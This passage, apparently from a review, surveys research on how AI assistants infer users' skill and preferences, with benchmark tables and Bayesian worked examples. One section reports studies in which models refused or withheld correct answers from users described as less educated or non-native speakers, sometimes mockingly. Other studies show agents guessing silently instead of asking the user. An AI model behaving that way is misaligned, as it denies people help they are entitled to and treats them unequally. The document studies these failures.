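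The user ratings are also rough. Three of the researchers checked 150 conversations, using a three-level scale because they found five levels too hard to tell apart, and agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. The prompt's definition of a novice includes someone who asks vague or general questions, which an expert in a hurry also does. A beginner may be pleased with an expert answer they cannot follow or check, so satisfaction does not measure understanding either.

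### Typing patterns and self-ratings

People may type a technical term more smoothly when they know it well than when they have just encountered it. Park, Tark and Gong (2026) tested this in *ExPerT* with 40 students, who used a chatbot to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business. Before sending each query, students rated their own expertise on it from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), which produced 1,270 labelled queries.

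ExPerT records how long the person holds each key, the gaps between keys, the typing speed and the number of corrections, and summarises them for each word. A language model then receives this summary with the query and predicts the student's rating. Its predictions were off by 0.398 of a level on average:

| Method | Average error in levels |
|---|---|
| Palta and colleagues' method | 1.307 |
| Best earlier method | 1.162 |
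| Guessing "novice" every time | 0.95 |
| ExPerT, typing only | 0.790 |
| ExPerT, text only | 0.488 |
| ExPerT, text and typing | 0.398 |

The third row follows from the students' ratings, just over half of which were "novice". None of the earlier methods in the comparison did as well as always guessing "novice", so ExPerT's beating them by 65.7% is less impressive than it sounds. Compared with ExPerT's own text-only version, which is a fairer baseline, adding the typing data reduced the error by 0.09 of a level.

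Most of ExPerT's remaining advantage probably comes from the information it had about each student. Its prompt included ten other queries from the same student, with the student's own ratings of them. The model was instructed to estimate the student's usual level from these examples and, by default, to stay within one level of it. Palta and colleagues' method used the student's queries but none of the ratings. The ratings do not fully explain the advantage, since small neural networks trained on the same students' labelled queries still had an error of at least 0.865. But ExPerT did worse when its examples came from other people, as they would have to for an assistant with a new user.

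Typing data can improve an estimate of expertise based on text. In one case, a student who claimed to be an expert asked the chatbot to tell them everything it knew about two methods of scheduling computer processes. From the text alone, the model predicted "novice" because the request was so broad. When the model also had data showing that the student had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, it predicted "expert". Fluent typing can also be misleading. In another case, the version that used only typing data rated a self-described beginner as proficient.

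Park and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can also change how someone types. Their chatbot did not allow copying and pasting. Pasted messages would have left it with little typing to analyse. The developer who pastes in a certificate error would give ExPerT almost nothing beyond the text.

The labels also have limits, because they record what students thought they knew. A student who consistently overrated themselves would lead ExPerT to overrate them too, and its estimates would still score as accurate. The self-ratings do seem to reflect real differences in knowledge. In a nine-question quiz after the tasks, self-described novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 depending on the subject, and those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7. But some students lowered their ratings during a session after meeting unfamiliar concepts,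 although they had probably not lost any skill.

Sixteen of the students later rated answers to their earlier queries on a five-point scale. Ordinary answers averaged 3.59, answers that took account of the student's self-rated expertise averaged 4.01, and answers based on ExPerT's prediction averaged 3.98. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, which is encouraging for ExPerT. It also suggests that an assistant could get most of the benefit by asking users to rate their own expertise, especially since ExPerT needs ten self-ratings from a person to work at its best.

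### When an assumed skill becomes a preference

In the exam study, Siyan and colleagues asked participants about their job and their experience with the platform instead of using their expertise classifier. Experts helped them estimate what an average person in each participant's role would know about each product area. The assistant was meant to give novices detailed explanations, examples and step-by-step directions in plain language, and to be brief and more technical with expert users.

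The assistant's prompt included a field called "User Preferences", which the software filled in from the person's assumed expertise. It recorded novices as preferring readable answers with less jargon, and experts as preferring the opposite, along with shorter answers. Participants had not stated any of these preferences. The memory system MAPLE, described earlier, listed a skill among preferences, whereas this software derived preferences from an estimate of skill. The misattribution is therefore built into the design, however accurate the estimate is. A program that later read the field could not distinguish an engineer who had asked for short answers from one whose job title merely suggested them.

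Siyan and colleagues also kept each person's expertise fixed throughout the study so that classifier errors would not affect the results. This makes sense in an experiment, but it means that if the assistant explained a concept during the first exam question, it would still treat the concept as new to that user in the eighth.

Sixteen people took part, and the researchers analysed 13 after excluding three experts who never used the assistant. Each participant answered one set of eight questions with the ordinary assistant and another set with the personalised one, with ten minutes for each. The scores cover only the questions on which people consulted the assistant:

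| Users | Ordinary assistant | Personalised assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (5) | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediates (4) | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts (4) | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| All (13) | 58.1% | 62.0% |

With so few people, these differences could easily be chance. The drop among intermediates is at most about two answers across the whole group.

During the exam, participants found the personalised assistant slightly more helpful but also harder to understand and more mentally demanding, and non-experts thought the ordinary assistant suited their level better. Siyan and colleagues then showed four of the novices both versions of some answers without a time limit. The novices preferred the personalised version in 79% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for how well it suited their expertise. Their skill had probably changed little between the two tests, but they wanted different answers when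 they had time to read them. A fixed rule that novices prefer detail cannot account for that change.

Designers disagree about how a user's expertise should affect answer length. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) assumes that novices need short answers because too much information overwhelms them. Two assistants could therefore both classify someone as a novice but record opposite preferences about length.

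### Tracing knowledge from a tutoring conversation

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) needs a series of right and wrong answers, each tied to a skill. In a tutoring conversation, a language model can try to produce that series from ordinary sentences. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model tutors, describes a method by Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) in which the model identifies the skills involved in each exchange and estimates whether the student's reply was correct. Huang and colleagues (2026) later connected this evidence to the student's ability and the difficulty of the question, as item response theory does.

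Suppose a tutor asks the developer what could happen if a program does not check a server's certificate. If the developer answers that someone could impersonate the server, the model would label the skill as something like "knows what certificate checks prevent" and mark the answer correct. A BKT-style update could then raise the estimate for that skill.

This adds two sources of error before tracing begins, since the model may choose the wrong skill or misjudge the reply. Adak and colleagues warn that a poor list of skills can produce estimates that are consistent with each other but useless for teaching. For instance, if the label were just "web security", a good answer about passwords would raise the tutor's estimate of what the developer knows about certificates.

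An accurate estimate also has to affect what the tutor does. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 20 explicitly estimated the learner's state, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose a later action. Only nine combined such an estimate with an explicit teaching policy and measured an outcome for the learner or the task. The survey also cites Borchers and Shou (2025), who found that language-model tutors responded only weakly to information about students' errors and skills.

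These methods transfer only partly to a general assistant. A tutor asks questions with known answers, and the student has usually agreed to learn. Most people who ask an assistant for help never answer a question that would test what they know. An assistant could ask one, but a user who only wants a working deployment may ignore it or answer carelessly, for much the same reasons that students game a tutor.

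### Simulated users who learn

Lee, Jin and colleagues (*KNOWSIM*, 2026) built simulated users whose knowledge they could set, because it is hard to know what a real user knows. KnowSim represents a topic as a map of concepts and links each concept to the ones a person needs to understand first. For each concept, a simulated user is unaware of it, struggles with it, is partly familiar with it, or knows it well.

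After each reply from the assistant, a language model judges whether the reply explained each concept well, only mentioned it or left it out. A good explanation moves the user up one level, unless they lack the necessary background or the conversation is overloading them. Mentioning a concept can only make the user aware of it. The method assumes that users forget nothing during a conversation, which is reasonable over 15 turns but would not be over several months.

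Lee and colleagues compared KnowSim with 705 conversations between real people and assistants about competition mathematics and expert-level questions. When people's ratings or test results differed noticeably between two assistants, KnowSim ranked the same one higher in 73% of comparisons for mathematics and 74% for the expert-level questions. Agreement was highest for novices (23 of 25 comparisons) and no better than chance for intermediate mathematics users.

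It is less clear whether KnowSim worked because it modeled learning. On overall quality, the only measure that all the simulators shared, KnowSim agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons (77%), and a simpler simulator whose users did not learn agreed in 16 (73%).

The team then used KnowSim to test nine assistants and found that the best one depended on the user. DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most but also overloaded them nearly the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro taught them somewhat less, but it overloaded them the least and had the highest quality rating. Across all the assistants, 65% of the concepts explained to novices were beyond them or wasted because of overload, while advanced users already knew 89% of the concepts explained to them. KnowSim complements the Copilot study, where novices seemed content with expert answers, because it measures what simulated users absorb as well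 as how good the conversation seems.

KnowSim measures how well an assistant's explanations suit the user, but not whether the assistant has estimated the user's knowledge correctly. Lee and colleagues say that estimating a real person's starting knowledge from an open-ended conversation remains difficult. Their simulated users all want to understand the topic, and they do not get bored or frustrated as people do. Because the goal is fixed in advance, as in tutoring software, KnowSim cannot test whether an assistant notices that a user wants a finished result rather than a lesson.

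Simulated people may also be unrealistic in ways that such tests miss. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *StudentSim* that GPT-5.4, prompted to act as a particular chess player, chose that player's actual move only 23% of the time. A model they trained on players' games did so 51% of the time. KnowSim avoids part of this problem by updating the simulated user's knowledge with fixed rules, although a language model still writes what the user says.

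### When a low estimate brings a worse answer

Adapting an explanation to a beginner should not change the facts in it, but MIT researchers found that it sometimes did. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. All three models were less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little formal education or a non-native English speaker. The effects were smaller on science exam questions, and for GPT-4 they were not significant.

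Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions for less educated users who were not native speakers, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama showed no such increase. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users. In one refusal, Claude described the question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village."

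The model answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it had the knowledge. It seems to have treated a lack of schooling as a lack of skill in the subject, and then as a reason to withhold the answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may contribute to this behavior, because raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They acknowledge that people do not usually introduce themselves like this and that some of their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects.

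Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran a broader test with six models and five sets of factual questions. For three Claude models, they varied the user's apparent reading level through descriptions such as a young student who likes learning about famous doctors. The table shows the share of correct answers from an older and a newer model:

| Questions and model | No description | Advanced reader | Basic reader |
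|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts, Claude Sonnet 3 | 12.2% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Short facts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 31.5% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| Medical research, Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2% | 40.8% | 31.0% |
| Medical research, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2% | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Advanced science, Claude Sonnet 3 | 31.2% | 36.0% | 32.6% |
| Advanced science, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 54.7% | 53.8% | 48.5% |

In the newer model, the gap between advanced and basic readers almost disappeared on medical questions but was a statistically significant 5.2 points on advanced science. Stated expertise had less consistent effects than reading level. Sonnet 3 answered more of the short factual questions correctly for people with little authority in the subject than for leading specialists, but it did better for the specialists on advanced science.

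Even irrelevant descriptions could cause failures. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding an unrelated description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model answered the question without the description but declined to answer with it, citing a lack of knowledge. An instruction to act as an objective question-answering assistant usually helped. It reduced the effect of an unrelated description on Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on short factual questions from 22% to 0.3%. The gaps in the table remain even with this instruction.

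All of these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may treat such descriptions differently. The KnowSim tests used more recent models and found a different inequality. Eight of the nine assistants received lower quality ratings with simulated novices than with advanced users. GPT-5.4, for example, averaged 5.2 out of 10 with novices and 7.1 with advanced users. Underestimating the novices is unlikely to be the main cause, because so many of the explanations were too hard for them. Assistants can serve beginners badly by not adjusting to them at all, as well as by expecting too little of them.

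People can also get worse results without saying anything about themselves. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that less fluent English in a prompt leads to less fluent English in the reply. Someone who asks for help with an email because they find English difficult may therefore get an email with mistakes in it, as if the assistant had taken their errors for a style they wanted.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that, in the United States, AI agents succeeded less often for speakers of African American English than for speakers of Standard American English. The gap was nearly 12 percentage points among people aged 35 to 54 and 19 points among those aged 55 and over. A dialect gap remained after the researchers accounted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agents may have misunderstood the requests or judged the speakers to be less capable, but success rates alone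 are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

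## What assistants get wrong when they read choices as preferences

Assistants estimate what a user wants and how skilled they are from much the same behaviour. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually personalise an assistant by training a model on a person's past interactions or by giving the assistant a stored profile to consult. Both methods use what the user picked, edited or accepted before to predict what they will want next. This works if people choose what serves them and go on wanting it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

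### Preferred plans and helpful plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people choose what helps them. They had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 questions, either arithmetic word problems or trivia questions that required several facts. For each question they attempted, the 126 participants chose the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. They then received one of the two plans at random and had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for the trivia.

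Because the assignment was random, the researchers could compare how people did with the plan they had chosen and with the one they had rejected. They rarely found a difference in accuracy or speed.

Balepur and colleagues also estimated which plan in each pair was more helpful. A skilled person may succeed with a bad plan and an unskilled one may fail with a good plan, so they used item response theory to separate the two:

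$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(\gamma(\theta - \beta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's skill, $\beta$ is how hard the question is with that plan, and $\gamma$ is how strongly success depends on skill. The plan with the lower $\beta$ is more helpful. The estimate also used the time people took to answer correctly, but not the time they took to fail, because a long failure could mean either confusion or persistence.

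The table shows how often different judges picked the more helpful plan. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Judge | Arithmetic | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of participants | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, predicting which plan would help people | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o, from its own results with each plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% |

A *reward model* is a program that scores a language model's replies during training. Most reward models learn from people's comparisons, so if people prefer unhelpful plans, a language model trained on those scores may learn to write them. In trivia, all six reward models matched people's preferences more often than they matched what helped, while the arithmetic results were mixed.

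The participants were probably somewhat better judges than these figures suggest. The study had only about seven attempts per plan, so some of its "more helpful" labels must be wrong, which pulls every score towards 50%. For instance, if 80% of the labels were right, people who truly picked the better plan 60% of the time would score 56%. The comparison between chosen and rejected plans, which does not depend on these labels, also showed little benefit from choosing.

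People tended to prefer plans with fewer steps, but in arithmetic the number of steps did not predict which plan helped. Familiar methods could also mislead them. One question asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers per game. Most people preferred a plan that found the season's total from three-pointers and then divided by the number of games. Only 30% of those who followed it were right on the first try. Everyone who followed the other plan, which started with her average of 23 points per game, got it right.

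The study set the participants' goal and paid bonuses for speed and accuracy, so their choices mostly show what they expected to work. In the choice rule from the research on mistaken beliefs, this expectation comes from the person's internal model, which can be wrong even when the goal is known. An assistant that recorded "prefers to work from totals" would be storing a belief about arithmetic as a preference.

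This matters less when the choice is a matter of taste. Someone who picks savoury food over sweet is unlikely to be wrong about which they like. Balepur and colleagues accept that preferences still count when people want help with a task, and warn that optimising only for helpfulness could be paternalistic. The danger is greatest when a user chooses between ways of doing something they do not fully understand, as the developer did with the certificate check.

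### When a preference changes

A preference can also go out of date. Liang and colleagues built an agent that keeps written notes about each user and updates them in two ways. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks before acting. If the user objects to the result, the agent revises its notes.

In one example, an agent asks Kate which drink she likes, and she says Coke. It later brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea then. The next time she is sleepy, it brings tea, but she has since switched to coffee and has to correct it again.

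They tested the design on simulated users with two kinds of task, handling objects around a home or office and shopping online. Once the agents had learned the users' preferences, the researchers changed those preferences and let the agents learn again. The table gives success rates on new tasks after each round of learning, with no feedback during the test:

| Agent | Objects, original preferences | Objects, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
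|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the object tasks, the agent that could only ask beforehand did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its old notes seemed to answer every question, so it stopped asking. The shopping results do not show the same harm. Every agent with a memory did better on the shopping tasks after the change than before, possibly because the second round was easier or the extra practice helped.

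Liang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, an agent needs both kinds of feedback. Suppose a user's preferences change $K$ times over $T$ tasks, and a share $\gamma$ of the tasks are ambiguous. The agent asks $k$ questions about each ambiguous task, each with $m$ equally informative answers, and corrects its notes after the first mistake that follows each change. Apart from a constant factor, its expected number of mistakes is then at most

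$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

With 1,000 tasks, 200 of them ambiguous, three changes in total, and two three-way questions for each ambiguous task, the number of mistakes comes to 3 + 200/9, or about 25. Without corrections, mistakes could keep growing in proportion to the total number of tasks.

The proof assumes that the user notices each mistake and that their feedback reveals the right action. This is reasonable for drinks, but a developer who does not know what the certificate setting does has no reason to object when an assistant disables the check again. Without an objection, the agent does not update its notes. Corrections therefore work worst for beginners, whose stored preferences are most likely to be wrong.

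### Staleness and overreach

An assistant may also keep following an old preference after the user has shown signs of a change. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 25,006 turns of conversation with simulated users. They call a preference *established* if the user has stated it and not contradicted it, *uncertain* if the evidence is ambiguous, and *revised* if newer evidence has replaced it.

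People first judged replies in 500 dialogues. They chose a reply that acted directly on the stored preference in 90.4% of cases where the preference was established, but in only 8.5% where it was uncertain and 6.2% where it had been revised. In the uncertain and revised cases, they usually wanted the assistant to ask, check, offer options or acknowledge the change.

The models could often recognise a suitable reply but did not write one themselves. In the multiple-choice test, two of the four replies were suitable, so guessing would score 50%:

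| State of the preference | Suitable reply chosen | Suitable reply written |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% |

The models nearly always followed a strategy when they were told which one to use. But giving them a memory that correctly labelled each preference as established, uncertain or revised raised the share of suitable replies by less than one percentage point.

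Two of the errors come from treating a stored preference as more reliable than it is. *Staleness* means acting on an old preference as if it were current. One simulated user usually booked three-star hotels but hinted that she might spend more on a reunion. When she later asked for a reunion checklist, the stale reply still used a three-star budget.

*Epistemic overreach* means basing a reply on an assumption about the user's preference without saying that it is an assumption. It also covers acting as if the user has changed their mind when they have not. In one example, a user mentioned having an Android phone and asked how to set up an automation on it. The assistant replied that the user seemed to be leaving Spotify for YouTube Music.

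Human annotators sorted the models' failures by type. The last two columns below convert their figures into rough shares of all replies, by multiplying them by how often the models' written replies were unsuitable:

| State of the preference | Staleness, share of failures | Overreach, share of failures | Staleness, share of all replies | Overreach, share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 3% |
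| Uncertain | 10.7% | 16.7% | 7% | 11% |
| Revised | 29.9% | 14.6% | 16% | 8% |

For staleness after a revision, the paper gives 29.9% in one passage and 25.1% in another. Overreach makes up the largest share of failures when a preference is established, but the models rarely fail in that state. As a share of all replies, overreach is probably most common when the evidence is uncertain. The most frequent failure in that state, at 42.7%, was not asking about something unresolved.

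### A changed preference or a gain in skill

Neither Liang and colleagues nor Dey and colleagues separated a changed preference from a gain in skill. Both groups wrote the changes into simulated users' profiles without modelling how a user's knowledge affects their choices.

If the developer disables the certificate check in March and asks for valid certificates everywhere in May, Liang and colleagues' agent would probably replace its old note with a new one, and Dey and colleagues would classify the preference as revised. But the developer may have cared about security all along and since learned what the setting does. In that case, "prefers to skip certificate checks" was never true, so it was overreach in March rather than a preference that became stale in May.

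An assistant might weigh the two explanations with Bayes' rule, as in this invented example. Suppose that in March it thinks the developer is equally likely to be a careful beginner or a careless expert. Over the next two months, a careful beginner has a 30% chance of learning about the risk and asking for valid certificates, while a careless expert has a 3% chance of starting to care about security and making the same request. If the developer makes the request, the probability is 91% that they learned something and 9% that their values changed.

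The explanation affects what the assistant should do next. If the developer has learned about certificates, the assistant should point out the checks they disabled in earlier projects and be more doubtful of other notes based on what they did in March. If their priorities have changed, the earlier projects may be as they intended. Overwriting the note makes it harder to tell which explanation is right, because the assistant loses the record of what the developer used to do.

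In the hotel example, Dey and colleagues treat the move from three stars to four as a revised preference, but someone who spends more on a reunion may go straight back to three-star hotels afterwards. They would have had a different goal for one trip, with no lasting change in what they like.

### Guessing instead of asking

When the notes leave something open, an agent has to ask or guess. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone. The agents received 3,051 past events from a fictional user's life and could question a language model playing that user. Each request left out some details. The agent could infer some of them from the history, such as the user's usual restaurant, but only the user could supply others, such as how many people were coming to dinner.

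Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got only 47.7% of tasks entirely right. The tasks averaged 0.89 details that only the user could supply, yet the agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 times per task. Claude Opus 5 obtained about 44% of those details by asking.

Ning and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can go wrong by not asking the user. In a *silent guess*, the agent recognises that a detail is open and fills it in anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning, then decided against it. In a *silent default*, the agent never notices that there is a decision to make. One agent booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in. The designers made the correct answers differ from such defaults where they could, so accepting a default would probably be wrong less often in ordinary use.

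Agents given more history asked fewer unnecessary questions and were better at inferring the user's habits, but they did not get better at noticing what the history left out. Of the details only the user could supply, Qwen3.8-27B obtained 33.6% with less history and 21.2% with all of it.

Telling agents to ask before they start also meant that a smaller share of their requests was useful. The share of Claude Sonnet 5's requests that produced new and necessary information fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, even though its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8% and it obtained 85.0% of the details instead of 25.7%.

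The scoring counts a consistent habit as a preference. Where a user's history was mixed, the researchers edited it until it supported a clear preference. In ten tasks the preference has changed, as when a traveller who used to choose window seats now chooses aisle seats. No task involves a habit that comes from not knowing the alternative. If the benchmark included the developer's three disabled checks, an agent that disabled a fourth could score well for having learned the user's preference.

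Silent defaults could also make a user's history misleading. If an agent accepts a pre-filled setting, the resulting booking or purchase looks like any other in the user's record. A later assistant could count the setting as evidence of what the user likes, although the user never considered it.

### Goals that rest on a mistaken belief

People sometimes leave a goal unstated because they are wrong about how the assistant will act. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay their rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from their current account, triggering overdraft fees. It meets the stated goal but misses the one the person thought was safe to leave out.

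Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could find such goals in 500 planning puzzles. They created two versions of each puzzle. The machine's version had the true starting facts but only some of the person's goals. The person's version included two to four false beliefs about the starting facts, which made the puzzle look easier than it was. The language model received both sets of starting facts, the machine's list of goals and the plan the person expected the machine to follow. It had to work out all of the person's goals.

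The expected plan helps identify a person's goals because it would achieve them if the person's beliefs were right. It would also have side effects, which the model still has to separate from what the person wants.

None of the models asked a question unless the researchers told them to. When the models did ask, another language model that knew the goals answered for the person. The table shows how often they found all the missing goals without adding false ones, for the two models that completed most puzzles in all five domains:

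| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Childsnack | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Driverlog | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellite | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Asking helped Gemma a great deal in a block-stacking task (Blocksworld), but made almost no difference to either model in planning satellite observations. One reason is that the models also added more false goals after asking. Qwen included false goals in about 36% of its answers, up from 11%. The simulated person also sometimes mixed false statements into otherwise correct answers.

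In some ways the test was easier than a real conversation. It gave the models a full description of what the person believed, which an assistant normally has to infer. The simulated person also often listed their goals outright, while a real user may not realise that a goal needs stating. But Gemma and Qwen are fairly small models, with 26 and 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The results show that a model can have an accurate account of a person's mistaken beliefs and still fail to use it to identify their goals.

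### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies ask their models, in published rules, to infer more than the literal request. The current version of Claude's constitution dates from January 21, 2026, and Askell and colleagues call it "the final authority on our vision for Claude."

Anthropic says Claude also uses the constitution to write training examples and rank possible replies. These rankings do not depend on which reply a user likes, so they might avoid some of the mistakes that Balepur and colleagues found. But the model doing the ranking still has to judge what would help, and GPT-4o, a much older model, was only slightly better at this than people.

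OpenAI's rules put more weight on checking what the user wants. In an overview of an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI says models should work to "understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and uncertain details". In the October 2025 version of the spec itself, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the rules on inferring goals, although they mention some small edits without describing them. Two of the listed changes are relevant to mistaken beliefs. One clarifies how models should respond to false premises, and the other adds a section on being clear about what models can and cannot do. If the developer writes that the certificate setting only hides a warning, the model can correct this without guessing what the developer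 values, but there is no stated premise to correct if the developer never mentions the setting.

Neither document assumes that someone who asks for code also wants to learn to write it, although Askell and colleagues make an exception for people who have said they want to improve. But a stated wish to learn can go out of date like any other stored preference. A developer who said in January that they wanted to understand security may have a deadline in May and want only a working connection. An assistant that responded with a lesson because of the January note would be making a staleness error, even though the developer had stated the preference explicitly.

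## How an assistant could estimate skill and goals separately

An assistant that stores a user's choices as preferences also needs to record how likely it is that the user understood each choice. Researchers have tested most parts of the procedure proposed below in tutors, simulations and small user studies, but apparently not the whole procedure.

1. Identify the domain of the task and look up the user's estimated skill in that domain.
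2. Adjust the estimate for the time since the last evidence, because the user may have learned or forgotten something.
3. Keep a separate estimate of what the user wants from this task and of any values it involves.
4. After each informative action, update both estimates together.
5. Decide whether to act, explain or ask.
6. Save the skill estimate with its date and evidence, and drop the goal when the task ends.

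For the first step, Siyan and colleagues built a classifier that sorted questions about their platform into product areas and agreed with rough labels 82% of the time. The domains have to be narrow. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* describes a study in which even people who knew about network security struggled to set up certificates on a web server, so a single estimate for "security" would have overstated their skill at this task.

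The third step is less developed. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and Lam, 2026) points out that personal AI systems record what people do without considering why, and proposes a way to infer motivations from many observations. In its example, a student asks about an algorithm's running time when an assignment is due within 24 hours, and the system infers that she has too many commitments and loves learning. She may also not understand running times, so the fourth step considers motivation and skill together.

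### One disabled check, two estimates

For the developer who disabled the certificate check, the assistant estimates how indifferent they are to security and how well they know the setting. The numbers here are invented. Real ones would have to come from outside knowledge about developers, because behaviour alone cannot show whether the developer didn't care about security or didn't know what the setting did.

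Suppose the assistant initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer is indifferent. A careful developer who understands the setting has a 5% chance of disabling the check, and an indifferent developer who understands it has a 60% chance. A developer who doesn't understand the setting has a 70% chance, whether careful or indifferent, because they think they are only getting rid of an error.

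If the assistant assumes that everyone understands the setting, it compares 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 with 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 and concludes that the developer is 75% likely to be indifferent.

Now suppose it gives this developer only a 30% chance of having the knowledge, and treats knowledge and indifference as unrelated at the start. There are four possibilities:

| Developer | Chance before | Chance of disabling | Product | Chance after |
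|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, knows | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 2% |
| Indifferent, knows | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.036 | 7% |
| Careful, does not know | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.392 | 73% |
| Indifferent, does not know | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.098 | 18% |

The chance of indifference is now 25%, barely above where it started, while the chance that the developer has the knowledge has fallen from 30% to 9%. The edit is therefore much stronger evidence about the developer's skill than about their values.

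A short formula shows why. Among people who know what the setting does, disabling it makes indifference 75% likely. Among people who don't, it leaves indifference at 20%. The answer is a mixture of the two:

$$P(\text{indifferent}) = 0.75 \times P(\text{knows}) + 0.20 \times P(\text{does not know})$$

Both chances of knowledge here are those after the edit. If the developer had started with a 90% chance of having the knowledge, that chance would have fallen to 67% after the edit, and the chance of indifference would have been 57%.

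If the developer, who is probably a beginner, disables a second check, the estimated chance that they are indifferent stays at 25%. An assistant that assumed the developer was knowledgeable would raise its estimate from 75% to 97%.

The assistant should store the four possibilities, not just the two totals. If the developer later mentions that they knew what the setting does before they made the edit, the chance of indifference should rise to 75%. An assistant that had stored only "25% indifferent" and "9% knowledgeable" would stay at 25%, because it would have lost the connection between them. Storing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten skills and five values, each either present or absent, already give 32,768 combinations. A workable version would link only the skills and values relevant to a particular action.

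### Why an old skill estimate misleads in both directions

Suppose 30% was a fair estimate in March, but the developer has since taken a course on certificates and the right figure is now 90%. If they disable a check, an assistant still using 30% will estimate the probability of indifference at 25% instead of 57%. It will probably explain something the developer already knows, and it won't ask why they disabled the check.

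The reverse can happen with a developer who configured certificates every day five years ago. If the assistant still estimates their skill at 90% when it should be 30%, it estimates a 57% chance that they are indifferent instead of 25%. This seems the worse mistake, because the assistant may not mention a risk that the developer would have wanted to avoid.

The error also affects the next task, which the assistant starts with the wrong estimate of the developer's knowledge. Using the outdated 30%, the assistant lowers that estimate to 9% after the edit, when the estimate should be 67%.

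The forgetting models in tutoring software suggest part of the remedy, which is to update the estimate as time passes, even without new evidence. If a beginner has a 30% chance of learning about the setting in two months, an estimated 9% chance in March that the user knows about it should rise to about 36% by May, ignoring forgetting. The learning rate is a guess, but Giles and Chan's simulations of learners suggest that it doesn't need to be exact.

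The other numbers can also go out of date or not apply. The 5% chance describes a careful expert deploying a public application. On a private test server, the same expert might disable the check half the time. If there is a 90% chance that the developer has the relevant knowledge, the edit would leave the probability that they are indifferent at 23%, so the assistant would learn almost nothing about their values.

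### Evidence that separates the two

How a user carries out a task with a stated goal is good evidence about their skill. If a developer asks for a secure connection and means it, indifference to security is an unlikely explanation for disabling the check. Suppose the assistant starts with a 30% estimate that the developer has the relevant knowledge. The estimate falls to 3% if the developer disables the check and rises to 58% if they leave it on.

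However, the assistant has to consider where the code came from. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) describes a laboratory study by Acar and colleagues in which developers who looked things up on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, wrote the most functional code but also the least secure. Those who used the official Android documentation wrote safer code that worked less well. The quality of a user's code therefore partly reflects the sources they used, and code that the assistant wrote is no evidence of the user's skill.

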